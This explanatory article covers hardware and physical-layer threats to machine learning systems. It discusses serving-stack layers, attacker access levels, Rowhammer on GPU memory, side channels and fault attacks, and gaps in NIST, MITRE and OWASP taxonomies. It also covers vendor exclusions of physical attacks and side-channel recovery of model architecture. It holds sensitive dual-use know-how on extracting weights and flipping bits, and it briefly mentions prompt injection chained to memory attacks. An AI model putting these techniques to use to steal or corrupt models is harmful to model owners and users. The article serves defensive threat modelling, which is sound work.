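# Hardware and Physical-Layer Threats in Machine Learning Threat Models

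## What lies beneath a machine learning model, and who can reach it?

A machine learning model consists of a large collection of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. The weights are stored in memory chips, and a processor runs the program. Both draw current from a power supply, in a building that people can enter. Hardware and physical-layer threats are attacks on this equipment. An attacker may use it to copy the model, read what its users typed, or make the machine store or compute a wrong value. Some of these attacks can work even when the training data is clean and the model software has no bugs.

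In this field, "physical" describes two largely unrelated kinds of attack. The first alters what a sensor picks up. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), mentions stop signs that a car's vision system mistook for speed limit signs, and people whose glasses led a recognition system to misidentify them. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) adds simpler tricks, such as changing a lens filter or placing a photograph in front of the camera. In all these cases the computer works as intended but receives a misleading image. The second kind targets the computer itself, such as by probing a circuit board, disturbing a memory cell or tampering with a chip. Attacks on the computer are the subject here, and "physical" refers to them from now on.

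### The four parts of a threat model

A claim that a chatbot is secure against such attacks has to specify the attacker. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2017) suggest replacing "secure" with "Secure against attacker A with resources R with probability P under conditions C". *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) points out that a defence can only be correct relative to some attacker, because any system withstands an adversary who observes and corrupts nothing, and none withstands an omnipotent one.

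A threat model states what the defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what that attacker can reach and do, and what the defender assumes is safe. NIST's online glossary describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a piece of data, a host or a whole system.

Papers divide a threat model into different parts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (2024), which deals with blockchains, uses assumptions, goals and capabilities. For hardware, it helps to use four parts: the asset, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, and the assumptions. The asset is a separate part because one machine can involve several owners: the weights belong to the developer, the question belongs to the user,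 and the computer often belongs to a cloud company. Access is separate because, at the hardware level, what attackers can do depends largely on which parts of the system they can reach.

NIST's *security* entry defines the three standard kinds of goal. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that the people entitled to it can access it promptly and reliably. A thief who copies a chatbot's weights violates confidentiality, a saboteur who changes a few of them violates integrity, and someone who severely slows the service violates availability. Machine learning papers tend to use "privacy" for what is called "confidentiality" in the rest of computer security. NIST notes that "privacy" then covers both a stolen model and exposed training data.

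*FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on phones, aims to stop an attacker from reading or altering the model's weights and the text going in and out. Its threat model therefore covers confidentiality and integrity, but not denial of service. The attacker has broken into the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, and can target any page of memory and any peripheral. *FlexServe* assumes that the kernel was uncompromised when the phone started, that the processor's protected partition and a small monitoring program are trustworthy, and that nobody mounts a side-channel or physical attack. When an ordinary app queries the model, a compromised kernel can still read the question and the answer, though not the weights. The design also offers no guarantee against a thief who has the phone and a laboratory. The paper states this limit openly, but a buyer who read only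 the word "secure" would miss it.

### One request on its way down

The serving stack is everything that turns a question to a chatbot into an answer, from the application to the building that houses the hardware. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), a study of attacks that slow such services down, describes a fairly ordinary server. It has eight NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) with 48 gigabytes of memory each, two 64-core central processors (CPUs) and a terabyte of main memory. It runs Linux, NVIDIA's driver, its CUDA platform for running general programs on GPUs, the machine learning library PyTorch, and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

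The question crosses the internet encrypted until the **application** decrypts it, and it stays in plain text from then on. The application may add instructions, fetch documents from a database and check the answer before sending it out. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to services built from several models, describes pipelines with all of these steps. The question, the fetched documents, the answer and usually the earlier conversation are therefore readable at this layer, but the weights are normally not present.

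The next layer is the **inference software**, vLLM in this example. It handles the text as tokens, numbered fragments of words that anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. It also groups the request with those of other users and decides where in GPU memory each user's data will go. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CPU schedules and issues the work while the GPU does the computing. The code on the CPU doesn't need to read users' data to move it, and the paper proposes encrypting that data, which is otherwise readable in main memory.

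Much of that data belongs to the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for each previous token so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Shi and colleagues exploited a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to make every request use the first request's cache. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a greeting addressed to Alice. An ordinary bug can have a similar effect. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for a time because a caching error had let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. Cached data can also be shared deliberately. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that when many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM can keep a single physical copy of the cached result and use it for all of them, by default across all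 customers.

The **driver** passes commands and data to the GPU. Part of it runs inside the kernel, with the kernel's privileges, and whoever controls it can read the weights it passes on at start-up and the tokens it passes on with each request. Driver authors have generally trusted the GPU to behave correctly. *GPUBreach* (2026) used corrupted GPU memory to gain control of the CPU, which is a reason to re-examine that trust.

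The **operating system** and the **hypervisor** sit below the driver's commands. The operating system divides one machine among programs, while the hypervisor divides it among virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a whole computer. Both manage main memory, so whoever controls either one can normally read the question, the answer, and the weights as they move from disk to GPU. An administrator may also be able to copy GPU memory directly, without involving the inference software.

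**Firmware** is the software built into devices such as the motherboard, the GPU, the network card, and the controller that staff use to manage a server remotely. It starts before the operating system, which has few ways to check it afterwards. How much data firmware can read varies a good deal by device. GPU firmware runs close to the model's weights, while a cooling fan's firmware has no sensitive data nearby.

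Then the request reaches the **GPU and its memory**, where nearly everything worth stealing is stored. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the software copies the weights into GPU memory when the service starts, where they stay unchanged while it runs, and how the GPU reads them again on every pass through the model. The same memory holds the KV cache and the *activations*, the values that each layer of the neural network passes to the next. None of this is encrypted, even in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, a form of trusted execution environment that controls who may read the memory. PyTorch and vLLM put the weights into large unbroken blocks, and *CloakLM* argues that this regularity is enough for someone with only a raw copy of the memory to work out where one layer ends and the next begins. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes,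 which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The **interconnect** is the wiring between these parts. PCIe links the CPU to the GPUs, NVLink links GPUs to one another, and a fast network links the racks. The weights cross PCIe at start-up and the tokens cross it with each request, usually unencrypted. If the model is too large for one GPU, activations travel between GPUs for every word of the answer. In a rented data centre, the cloud company owns the cables and switches, which may carry several customers' traffic.

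The lowest layer is **power and premises**. The current a chip draws and the faint radio noise it emits both vary with the work it is doing, so they carry traces of the computation, though nobody can read a prompt off a power cable as text. This layer also affects whether the system can run at all. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on small devices, notes that an attacker who only wants to stop the system has easier options than inducing errors in a chip, such as cutting off the power.

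### Five kinds of access

Few attackers can reach all of these layers. Banerjee and colleagues sort attackers into four levels, from remote software access to physical access. Jain and colleagues, who consider only weight theft, use three positions: a neighbouring customer or host, a stranger's GPU on the same fabric, and a person at the machine. The five kinds of attacker in the table cover both schemes and add one who watches network traffic.

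| Access | What the attacker has | What is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | An account, like any other customer | Their own prompts and answers, and how long each answer takes |
| Network observer | A view of the traffic to the service, or between its machines | Size and timing of encrypted messages; full contents on unencrypted links |
| Co-tenant | A program of their own on the same physical machine | Shared caches, shared memory chips, shared GPU time |
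| Privileged operator or firmware | Control of the operating system, the hypervisor or a device's firmware | Main memory, often GPU memory, and many of the machine's internal sensors |
| Person with physical or supply-chain access | Hands on the machine, or on its parts before delivery | Chips, circuit boards, cables, the power supply |

An attacker lower in the table cannot always do everything the one above can. A network observer, for example, sees the pattern of everyone's traffic, which a remote user does not, but may have no way to send the model a prompt. A co-tenant has no special privileges but shares hardware with the victim. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which describes an attack on GPU memory, assumes a co-tenant with ordinary user privileges whose programs take turns with the victim's on one cloud GPU. A service that has its machines to itself has no co-tenants,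 so this attacker is not part of its threat model unless someone first breaks in and starts running programs there.

Privileged operators are a difficult threat because the service often depends on them. For that reason, Shi and colleagues built two versions of their defence. The first trusts the operating system and hypervisor and distrusts only the inference software. The second distrusts all three, and its possible attackers include an administrator at an outsourced provider who collects users' data for training. Protecting against that administrator requires special hardware and reduces throughput by up to 10.7 per cent, compared with at most 5 per cent in the first version. Both versions treat side channels and denial of service as out of scope.

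Physical access may seem unlikely in a guarded data centre, but it is routine elsewhere. Smart cameras, drones and cars run models on hardware that their owners physically control. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of side channels, notes that an attacker can attach probes directly to such devices. The supply chain also gives attackers a kind of physical access before a device is in use. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) considers attackers who use untrusted design components or the fabrication process to hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in the chip.

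The Carnegie Mellon University slides define a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can reach and is able to exploit, so access alone is not enough for an attack. Attackers can also gain more access than they started with. For example, the flaw behind the Alice and Bob experiment allowed remote users to run their own code on the server.

### How memory holds a bit, and what a GPU adds

A server's main memory and its GPU memory are both dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) describes the cell that stores one bit as a capacitor, which holds a tiny electric charge, behind a transistor that acts as a switch. Most textbooks draw a full capacitor as 1 and an empty one as 0, though real chips also contain cells with the opposite convention. The cells form a grid. To read even one cell, the chip has to open its entire row by turning on all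 the switches in that row together, which lets the charges pass down vertical wires into a row buffer. The processor then takes the bytes it needs from the buffer.

Lin and colleagues give the dimensions of the GDDR6 memory in NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card. Each row holds one to two kilobytes, and each bank, a group of rows that share a buffer, contains 16,000 to 32,000 rows. After opening one row, the memory controller must wait about 45 nanoseconds before opening another in the same bank.

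The capacitors leak. Some cells keep their charge for many hours and others for only milliseconds, so the controller has to refresh every row on a schedule by reading and rewriting it. The usual limit between refreshes is 64 milliseconds for DDR4, a common type of main memory, and 32 for GDDR6. Lin and colleagues measured about 22 on their A6000. If something drains or adds enough charge between refreshes, the chip reads the wrong value, and the next refresh writes that value back at full strength. The machine then has no record that the bit was ever different, unless it keeps extra check bits. Rowhammer flips bits in one row this way, by opening nearby rows very often between refreshes.

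A GPU applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. NVIDIA's chips run threads, the smallest units of work, in groups of 32 that move in step, and thousands of threads can be active together. This suits neural networks, because running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Each cluster of cores has a small, fast cache, and all the clusters share a larger cache and the DRAM. Reading from the DRAM takes roughly 300 nanoseconds, about four times as long as reading from a CPU's memory. GPUs use two types of DRAM. GDDR chips lie flat around the processor and are used in gaming, workstation and some server cards. HBM stacks several layers of memory and is used only in server-class parts such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. Both types are organised similarly inside the chips, so stacking alone does not make HBM immune to disturbance. However, results from one type need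 to be tested on the other before they can be assumed to apply.

Shi and colleagues observe that a GPU serving a model runs a fixed set of small programs with few branches. That regularity let them work out in advance how data would flow through each program, and it also helps an outsider match a pattern of power use or memory traffic to a step in the computation. Sharing adds to the exposure, because two customers who take turns on one GPU use the same caches and possibly the same banks of memory.

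### Side channels and fault attacks

Attackers at these layers either observe the machine, for example through a side channel, or disturb it. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from hardware effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues add the state of shared caches and the delays that occur when a GPU switches from one customer's program to another's. The victim's computation still produces the correct result, so the output shows no sign of the attack.

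In a fault attack, the attacker makes the hardware store or compute a wrong value. *SoK* (2025), an introductory survey, lists the common laboratory methods: a brief disturbance of the chip's voltage or clock, a laser, or an electromagnetic pulse. These can flip a bit, force a bit to a set value, or make the processor skip an instruction. Faults often leave traces, such as crashes and error counts, which makes them easier to notice than a side channel.

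Sources define "side-channel attack" differently. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack* entry, in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, covers both observation and deliberate faults, and Mohammadi and colleagues likewise use the term for both passive and active attacks. Separating the two is more useful in a threat model, because a defence that hides timing does not protect against flipped bits. However, the two categories do not correspond exactly to the attacker's goals. Fault attacks can compromise confidentiality as well as integrity, and according to *The Weight of a Bit*, they began as a way of stealing cryptographic keys.

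Neither kind of attack necessarily requires physical access to the machine. Breier and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hardware attacks place stronger demands on the adversary, who has to be able to access the device physically. That is true of attacks that use lasers or circuit-board probes, but it no longer holds in general. Co-tenants can observe shared caches using software alone, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues flipped bits in a GPU's memory from an unprivileged program. By September 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, had done the same on four models of NVIDIA workstation card, three of which they rented from a cloud provider.

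## Why do threat models so often stop above the hardware?

People who write a threat model for an AI system often start from a published taxonomy, a list of known attacks sorted by type, and check which attacks apply to their system. If the list leaves something out, they are likely to leave it out too. The best-known lists for machine learning mention hardware, but usually in only a few sentences, and some of what they call "physical" attacks involve stickers meant to fool cameras rather than attacks on computer hardware.

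### What the main taxonomies cover

The earliest work had little reason to look below the software. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues separated attacks that tamper with a system's training from those that probe the finished system. Breier and colleagues credit them with the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning. The work mostly concerned intrusion detection, because people then used machine learning mainly to spot unusual network traffic. An intruder tries to evade such a detector by sending it misleading traffic, regardless of what kind of memory the detector uses.

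NIST's current taxonomy is much broader. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. In the introduction, they acknowledge that AI systems also face attacks on the platforms that run them, but deliberately leave those to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

Hardware does come up under model extraction, the theft of a model's design or weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic emissions, and another that used Rowhammer to help extract more complex image-recognition networks. They later mention sturdier architectures as a defence against side channels, but warn that well-resourced attackers can get around it. The glossary defines both "side channel" and "rowhammer attack". Together these passages total a few sentences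 in a document of more than 100 pages.

In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, Rowhammer appears as a way to learn a secret, not to damage a model. The integrity attacks are poisoning, which corrupts the model itself, and evasion, which feeds it doctored inputs. A flipped bit in a stored weight comes closest to model poisoning, since that category includes direct changes to a trained model. But the routes described are retraining, malicious updates from participants in shared training, and tampered components from suppliers, none of which involves disturbing a memory chip.

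MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains another widely used list, MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its hardware entry, which MITRE reprints in a companion catalogue of defences as MITRE D3FEND's *Hardware*, is two sentences long. The first is about attackers who disrupt or manipulate the hardware supply chain. The second describes what models run on, often specialised hardware such as GPUs, Google's TPU chips or embedded devices, and sometimes CPUs. The entry doesn't mention side channels, bit flips or co-tenants. It belongs to a wider technique, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, in which an attacker might corrupt hardware, data, software or the model.

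Elsewhere in ATLAS, "physical" refers to what a sensor picks up. MITRE D3FEND defines *Physical Environment Access* in terms of the place where a system collects its data, and its examples of *Physical Countermeasures* include patterned T-shirts, disguises and laser pointers. The description of model access in MITRE ATLAS ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to the physical environment where its data is collected, but omits the machine that runs the model. Someone who searched the catalogue for physical attacks could easily conclude that it covers them.

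ATLAS is growing quickly, but mostly in areas other than hardware. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project begun in 2024 helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. They name AI agents and large language models as the areas of expansion. They thank 16 organisations, including banks, security firms, Microsoft and Siemens, but not AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. The project's first attack scenarios for defenders to rehearse included prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that a chatbot reads. These priorities are reasonable for companies installing chatbots and agents, and they probably explain part of the imbalance.

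OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and ends with "unbounded consumption", meaning uncontrolled use of the model and its computing resources. None of the ten headings is about hardware, but two examples under the supply-chain heading concern the lower layers. One is flawed firmware on shared cloud servers, and the other is data that a program leaves in a GPU's local memory, where another program can read it.

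Some publications do include hardware. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counts servers, racks and data centres among the assets of a machine learning system, and briefly mentions CPU side channels and unpatched firmware. GCSCC (2026), a cybersecurity research centre at the University of Oxford, puts hardware first in its taxonomy of the AI supply chain.

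The omission is therefore partial. Most of these lists mention hardware sabotaged before delivery, and NIST's mentions hardware that leaks a model's weights. They have much less on attacks against a running machine by its other tenants, its administrators or building staff.

### Detailed hardware lists exist elsewhere

Leaving platform attacks to other taxonomies does little harm if readers can find them there, and they mostly can. MITRE itself runs several other catalogues. MITRE EMB3D, which covers embedded devices, has separate entries for power, electromagnetic and cache-timing side channels. It also distinguishes faults that change data from faults that change the path a program takes, and lists bus interception and reading memory chips. MITRE CWE, a catalogue of design weaknesses, lists physical side channels under hardware design and physical access. MITRE ATT&CK, the general catalogue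 of attacks on computer systems, describes how attackers can plant backdoors in servers, network equipment and peripherals before delivery. It recommends checking a machine's integrity at startup.

However, a security team still has to connect these lists to its model. EMB3D has an entry for faults that alter data in a device. To use it, a team running a language model would have to know which data matters, how far the effects of one wrong weight can spread, and whether anyone would notice them. Those are questions about machine learning, but NIST has left the attack to hardware specialists.

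General risk frameworks have a gap too. Breier and colleagues complained in 2020 that these frameworks predated attacks on machine learning and so failed to take them into account. If machine learning threat lists also give little coverage to hardware, an attack on a model through its hardware can be missing from both.

Defences from older fields don't always transfer to machine learning. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota et al., 2021) compares a model's weights with a cryptographic key. Encryption systems usually replace their keys from time to time, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect on each key. A deployed model has no built-in refresh, so an attacker can keep measuring the same weights. A chip that protects a short-lived key well enough may therefore not protect a model.

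### Reasons for the gap

Authors rarely explain why they stopped at a particular layer, so most of the reasons here are inferences from what they did write.

Researchers often treat a model as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs and ignore the machine that runs it. Much of the theory depends on this simplification, but it can make a model look safer than it is. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that exact extraction of a model is impossible, and that even building a copy that behaves identically is computationally prohibitive, but these results concern attackers who send queries. Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so queries can't reveal which arrangement the owner has. An attacker who copies the GPU's memory gets the exact weights.

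This can't be the whole explanation, because the NIST taxonomy also includes *energy-latency attacks*, in which an attacker chooses inputs that make the model run slowly, use more electricity and heat up the hardware. These effects don't exist if the model is treated as a pure function. Vassilev and colleagues could include these attacks because the attacker needs only queries, which suggests that how researchers define the attacker matters more than how they define the model.

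For systems that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues define attackers by six capabilities, which cover the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the test inputs, the source code and the ability to send queries. For generative systems they list four: control of the training data, control of the model, control of outside material the model reads, and the ability to send queries. Neither list includes running a program on the same machine, measuring its power use or handling its parts. Yet they explain in the same document's glossary that a Rowhammer attacker needs to run an unprivileged program on the victim's machine. A team that worked only from the capability lists would have no prompt to ask who else runs programs on its machines.

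Research on hardware attacks also developed in a different field. Dubey and colleagues explain that side-channel research concentrated on cryptography because that was the only area that needed confidentiality. When they wrote in 2021, the only two defences they knew of against power measurements on machine learning hardware came from their own earlier papers. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since the first covers defences against a single attack and the second covers a whole field, but they give some idea of where researchers have put their effort.

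The need for equipment probably also kept the fields apart. Anyone can try to fool a model they have downloaded, but measuring a chip's power use traditionally takes a probe, an oscilloscope and the right chip. That barrier has weakened. Dubey and colleagues noted that attackers could take some power measurements remotely, on reprogrammable chips that several cloud customers share, and Rowhammer requires only software.

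The division affects which attacks each field considers realistic. Banerjee and Sahu (2024) argue that researchers tend to study attacks on algorithms and attacks on platforms in isolation, although an attacker can combine them. They sketch a chain in which a prompt injection triggers a software bug, the bug hammers the memory, a bit flips, and the model computes a wrong result or leaks data. Each step supplies the access that the next one needs. A prompt specialist might dismiss the memory attack because it requires a program on the machine, while a hardware specialist might take that program for granted and not ask how it got there.

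Many people also believe that attackers seldom get access to the hardware. The lack of recorded hardware attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, though it doesn't show that they are common either. Tidjon and Khomh studied 89 reported attack scenarios and 854 machine learning code repositories. The most frequent flaws they found in the repositories were denial of service and buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug in software, but a search of code will naturally turn up software flaws. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and a side channel can go unnoticed because it leaves the model's output unchanged.

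The most persuasive reason is that attackers have easier targets than the hardware. In Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024), Ofir Israel of the security company Check Point pointed out that hackers can reach the data a GPU processes by attacking the operating infrastructure around it. A stolen administrator password, for example, may let an attacker access a model's weights without any knowledge of electronics. As long as that works, few attackers will try to tamper with a memory chip, and a defender with a limited budget should secure passwords first.

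This argument becomes weaker as security improves at the higher layers. If the owner encrypts the weights on disk and the administrator can no longer read them in memory, the password is no longer an easy alternative. Hardware attacks are also easier for some attackers than for others. A technician who works inside the data centre already has access to the building, and the owner of a smart camera has the device at home. Breier and colleagues list state-sponsored attackers with nearly unlimited resources as possible adversaries, and for them a laboratory is a minor expense.

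Finally, everyone can assume that hardware is somebody else's job. The model developer rents machines from a cloud company, which buys its processors from a chip maker, which designs them for a stated set of threats. Osborne (2026) observes in *AI's hidden attack surface* that companies' AI security has focused for years on the application layer, which is also the layer most of them control. They can change a chatbot's instructions but not the design of a GPU. Several suppliers publish the limits of their protections, which makes it easier to check whether they have taken on the remaining risk.

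### What the chip makers leave out

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to get at encrypted data in DDR5, a current type of server memory. It affects trusted execution environments, which chip makers sell as a way to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Both major makers of server processors responded on 28 October, and neither disputed the result.

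AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data while the machine was running. AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for isolating virtual machines from the host. AMD cites a table in an older technical paper on SEV-SNP, so the exclusion predates the attack.

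Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position in slightly narrower terms. Intel had already responded to Wiretap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory. Intel wrote that the new work extended one of them to several recent generations of its Xeon server processors, and that this did not change its earlier statement that "these types of physical attacks" were out of scope.

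NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives a fuller account of who has to trust whom. It describes a company sending private data to somebody else's model, which runs in a protected virtual machine with a GPU on a third party's server. The model's owner keeps the weights encrypted, and a separate authority releases the key only after the hardware has supplied signed evidence that the approved software is running, a process called attestation. The design should stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, a thief from taking usable weights off the disk, and either of them from inspecting the virtual machine with ordinary debugging tools.

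| Source | Technology | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | SEV-SNP virtual machines | Physical attacks |
| Intel | Encrypted memory on recent Xeon processors | Physical attacks of the interposer type |
| NVIDIA | Confidential virtual machines with GPUs | Physical attacks; side channels; denial of service; a malicious software image from the model's owner; flaws in the inference code; an application that logs users' data; a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release system |

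NVIDIA excludes different threats for different reasons. It leaves out denial of service because the platform operator can always switch the machine off or block its network connection, which encryption can't prevent. It leaves out flaws in the inference code because those are the responsibility of whoever writes it. The exclusion of physical attacks and side channels is harder to classify, because the people best able to carry them out may be the people the design is supposed to keep out.

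NVIDIA writes that nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data-centre and support staff, should be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". Because of that last phrase, the threat model covers a technician stealing the weights through an administrative console but not the same technician stealing them by opening the server's case and attaching a device to the memory.

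The document also includes a table that assigns responsibilities to seven parties, including the model's owner, the company that supplies the data, the platform operator and the authority that holds the keys. NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but not with unencrypted weights or memory. The table doesn't make any of the seven responsible for preventing physical attacks or side channels, and the chip maker has no row of its own. The operator controls the bare machine, so it presumably has to guard the machine too, but the document doesn't say so.

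### Hardware research has exclusions of its own

Specialists in hardware security also limit what they cover. Dubey and colleagues set out to stop an attacker from recovering a neural network's weights by measuring a chip's power use. They assume a quite strong attacker, who can handle the device or take measurements remotely, choose the inputs, and see the outputs. The attacker also knows the circuit down to each logic gate, so only the weights are secret.

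They exclude several other threats, including fault attacks. They don't try to keep the user's input private, so a chip could satisfy their threat model and still leak the picture it was classifying. They rule out bus snooping (reading data as it travels between components) because they assume standard techniques protect the weights in storage and in transit. They also don't hide the network's *hyperparameters*, such as its number of neurons, because someone who knows only those would still need the data and computing power to train a copy.

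Most of these choices make sense for the system Dubey and colleagues built. It recognises handwritten digits using three hidden layers of about 1,000 neurons each, with single-bit weights. The whole network fits on one chip and never fetches anything from outside memory while it runs, so there is little bus traffic to snoop on. A large language model constantly fetches its weights from separate memory chips, so the memory bus, which they could set aside, becomes one of the most exposed routes for an attack. A reader who skipped the paper's threat model could mistake the defence for general protection of machine learning hardware.

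Threat models also stay narrow because hardware protection adds so much overhead. Dubey and colleagues multiplied the chip area their design needed by the time it took, and the result was roughly five times higher for the protected version than for the unprotected one. That design protected one small network against one kind of measurement. If they had also tried to cover faults, input privacy and bus snooping, they might well have had no results to publish.

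### When is it legitimate to leave hardware out?

There is a good case for leaving hardware out of a threat model. A list of every conceivable attack gives readers little help in deciding what to fix first. Time spent on unlikely attacks is also time taken from likely ones. A company whose former employees still have administrator accounts should fix that before buying shielded server racks. Specialisation is useful too. Vassilev and colleagues can explain attacks on training data in depth partly because they don't also have to explain attacks on memory chips, which readers can find in other catalogues.

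Excluding hardware attacks from a threat model only works if people know about the exclusion and someone else takes responsibility for those attacks. Most of the documents here meet the first condition. NIST, AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, and Dubey and colleagues all state their limits, though a buyer may have to search for them. A threat model that never mentions hardware is worse, because readers can't tell whether its writers judged hardware attacks unlikely or never considered them.

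The second test is harder to pass, because several sensible exclusions can together leave an attack uncovered. Suppose a hospital wants to run a language model on patient records and rents a confidential GPU server so that the cloud company can't read them. The model's developer has checked its work against NIST's taxonomy, which leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity. The cloud company relies on confidential computing, but NVIDIA's trust model excludes physical attacks and side channels, and the processor's maker also excludes physical attacks. Only the cloud company's own locks, cameras and staff vetting then protect the records from a dishonest technician with an interposer, so the hospital is again relying on the cloud company, which it chose a confidential server to avoid.

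Leaving physical attacks out of a threat model may still be reasonable. Tampering with a server by hand is slower and riskier than typing a command, requires access to the right machine, and may leave evidence. Chip makers can also fairly argue that they don't run the buildings where their chips are used. Posting a guard at the door may protect against an outsider with an interposer and cost less than any change to the processor. This argument fails only when the threat is the operator, who employs the guard.

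The hospital should therefore ask who has accepted the risk that the chip makers declined. The cloud company could promise in the contract to control and record who opens the machines, and to report any tampering. The hospital could decide that the risk is small enough to accept itself, or keep its most sensitive records off rented hardware. Any of these would make someone responsible for the risk. The decision would also need a review date, because the facts that justified an exclusion can change, for example when a service moves from dedicated machines to a shared GPU to save money.

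## Can a model be copied by measuring the machine that runs it?

NVIDIA's trust model excludes side channels, which a thief could use to copy a model without opening its file. The measurements may reveal all of the model or only part of it. A model's *architecture* is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. A thief who learns only the architecture still has to train a copy, because the model also includes the weights.

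A model's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights. It is described by a fairly short list of numbers, each with a lasting effect on the machine. If a layer has twice as many neurons, the processor does about twice as many multiplications for it, fetches twice as many weights and usually stays busy for longer. Individual weights rarely have such visible effects. Multiplying by 0.31 normally takes as long as multiplying by 0.32 and uses the same memory addresses. Only a few bits inside the chip differ, for perhaps a billionth of a second, while thousands of other multiplications run at the same time.

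A thief also has to recover far more weights than layer sizes. But the weights don't have to be exact, which makes the job easier. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) points out that a neural network with slightly rounded weights still works, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless.

The architecture can be worth stealing by itself. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas note in *Cache Telepathy* (2018) that earlier attacks that copied weights through queries, or worked out whether a record was in the training data, assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. If the model's design is published, though, learning the architecture reveals little more than which model is running.

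### How the machine gives away a layer's size

Timing is the simplest clue. Each neuron applies an *activation function* to the sum of its weighted inputs, and some of these functions take much longer than others. Batina and colleagues timed four of them on a small embedded processor. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, while softmax took about 814. Tanh and sigmoid were close, at 185 and 189, but tanh ranged from 52 to 211 microseconds depending on the input, while sigmoid never took less than 152. An attacker who tries several inputs can therefore tell those two apart.

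Yan and colleagues used a processor's cache to work out the size of each matrix in a model. Mathematical libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and the block size is usually public. Another program on the same processor can detect when the victim uses certain parts of the shared cache, because its own memory accesses become faster or slower. The attacker uses these changes to count the blocks, then calculates the matrix size from the count and the block size.

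The matrix sizes then give the layer sizes. In a simple network where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the number of matrix multiplications equals the number of layers, and the dimensions of each weight matrix show how many neurons it connects. Image networks slide small square filters across a picture, which the software also turns into a matrix multiplication, so finding the filter size takes one more step. If the input matrix has 576 rows and the previous layer produced 64 channels, each filter covers 576 ÷ 64 = 9 positions, so it must be three wide and three high.

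Some details of a model's design leave no unique trace, so the attack produces a shortlist of possible designs. In the version published in 2020, Yan and colleagues cut the possible designs for the layers of VGG-16, a well-known image network, from more than 5.4 trillion to 16. For the modules of ResNet-50, a more complicated network, they cut them from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. An attacker could train and test every design on either shortlist. However, the attacker must run a program on the same processor chip as the victim and know the victim's mathematical library. The attack also targets CPUs, whereas large language models mostly run on GPUs.

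Memory traffic can reveal the same kind of information, even when the data is encrypted, because the addresses show how much data each layer fetches and when. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks that reconstructed encrypted image networks from memory access patterns on custom accelerators. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero to save time, which makes the traffic depend on the values as well as the layer sizes. According to Batina and colleagues, Hua and colleagues recovered the structure of two image networks, then exploited this shortcut to get weights.

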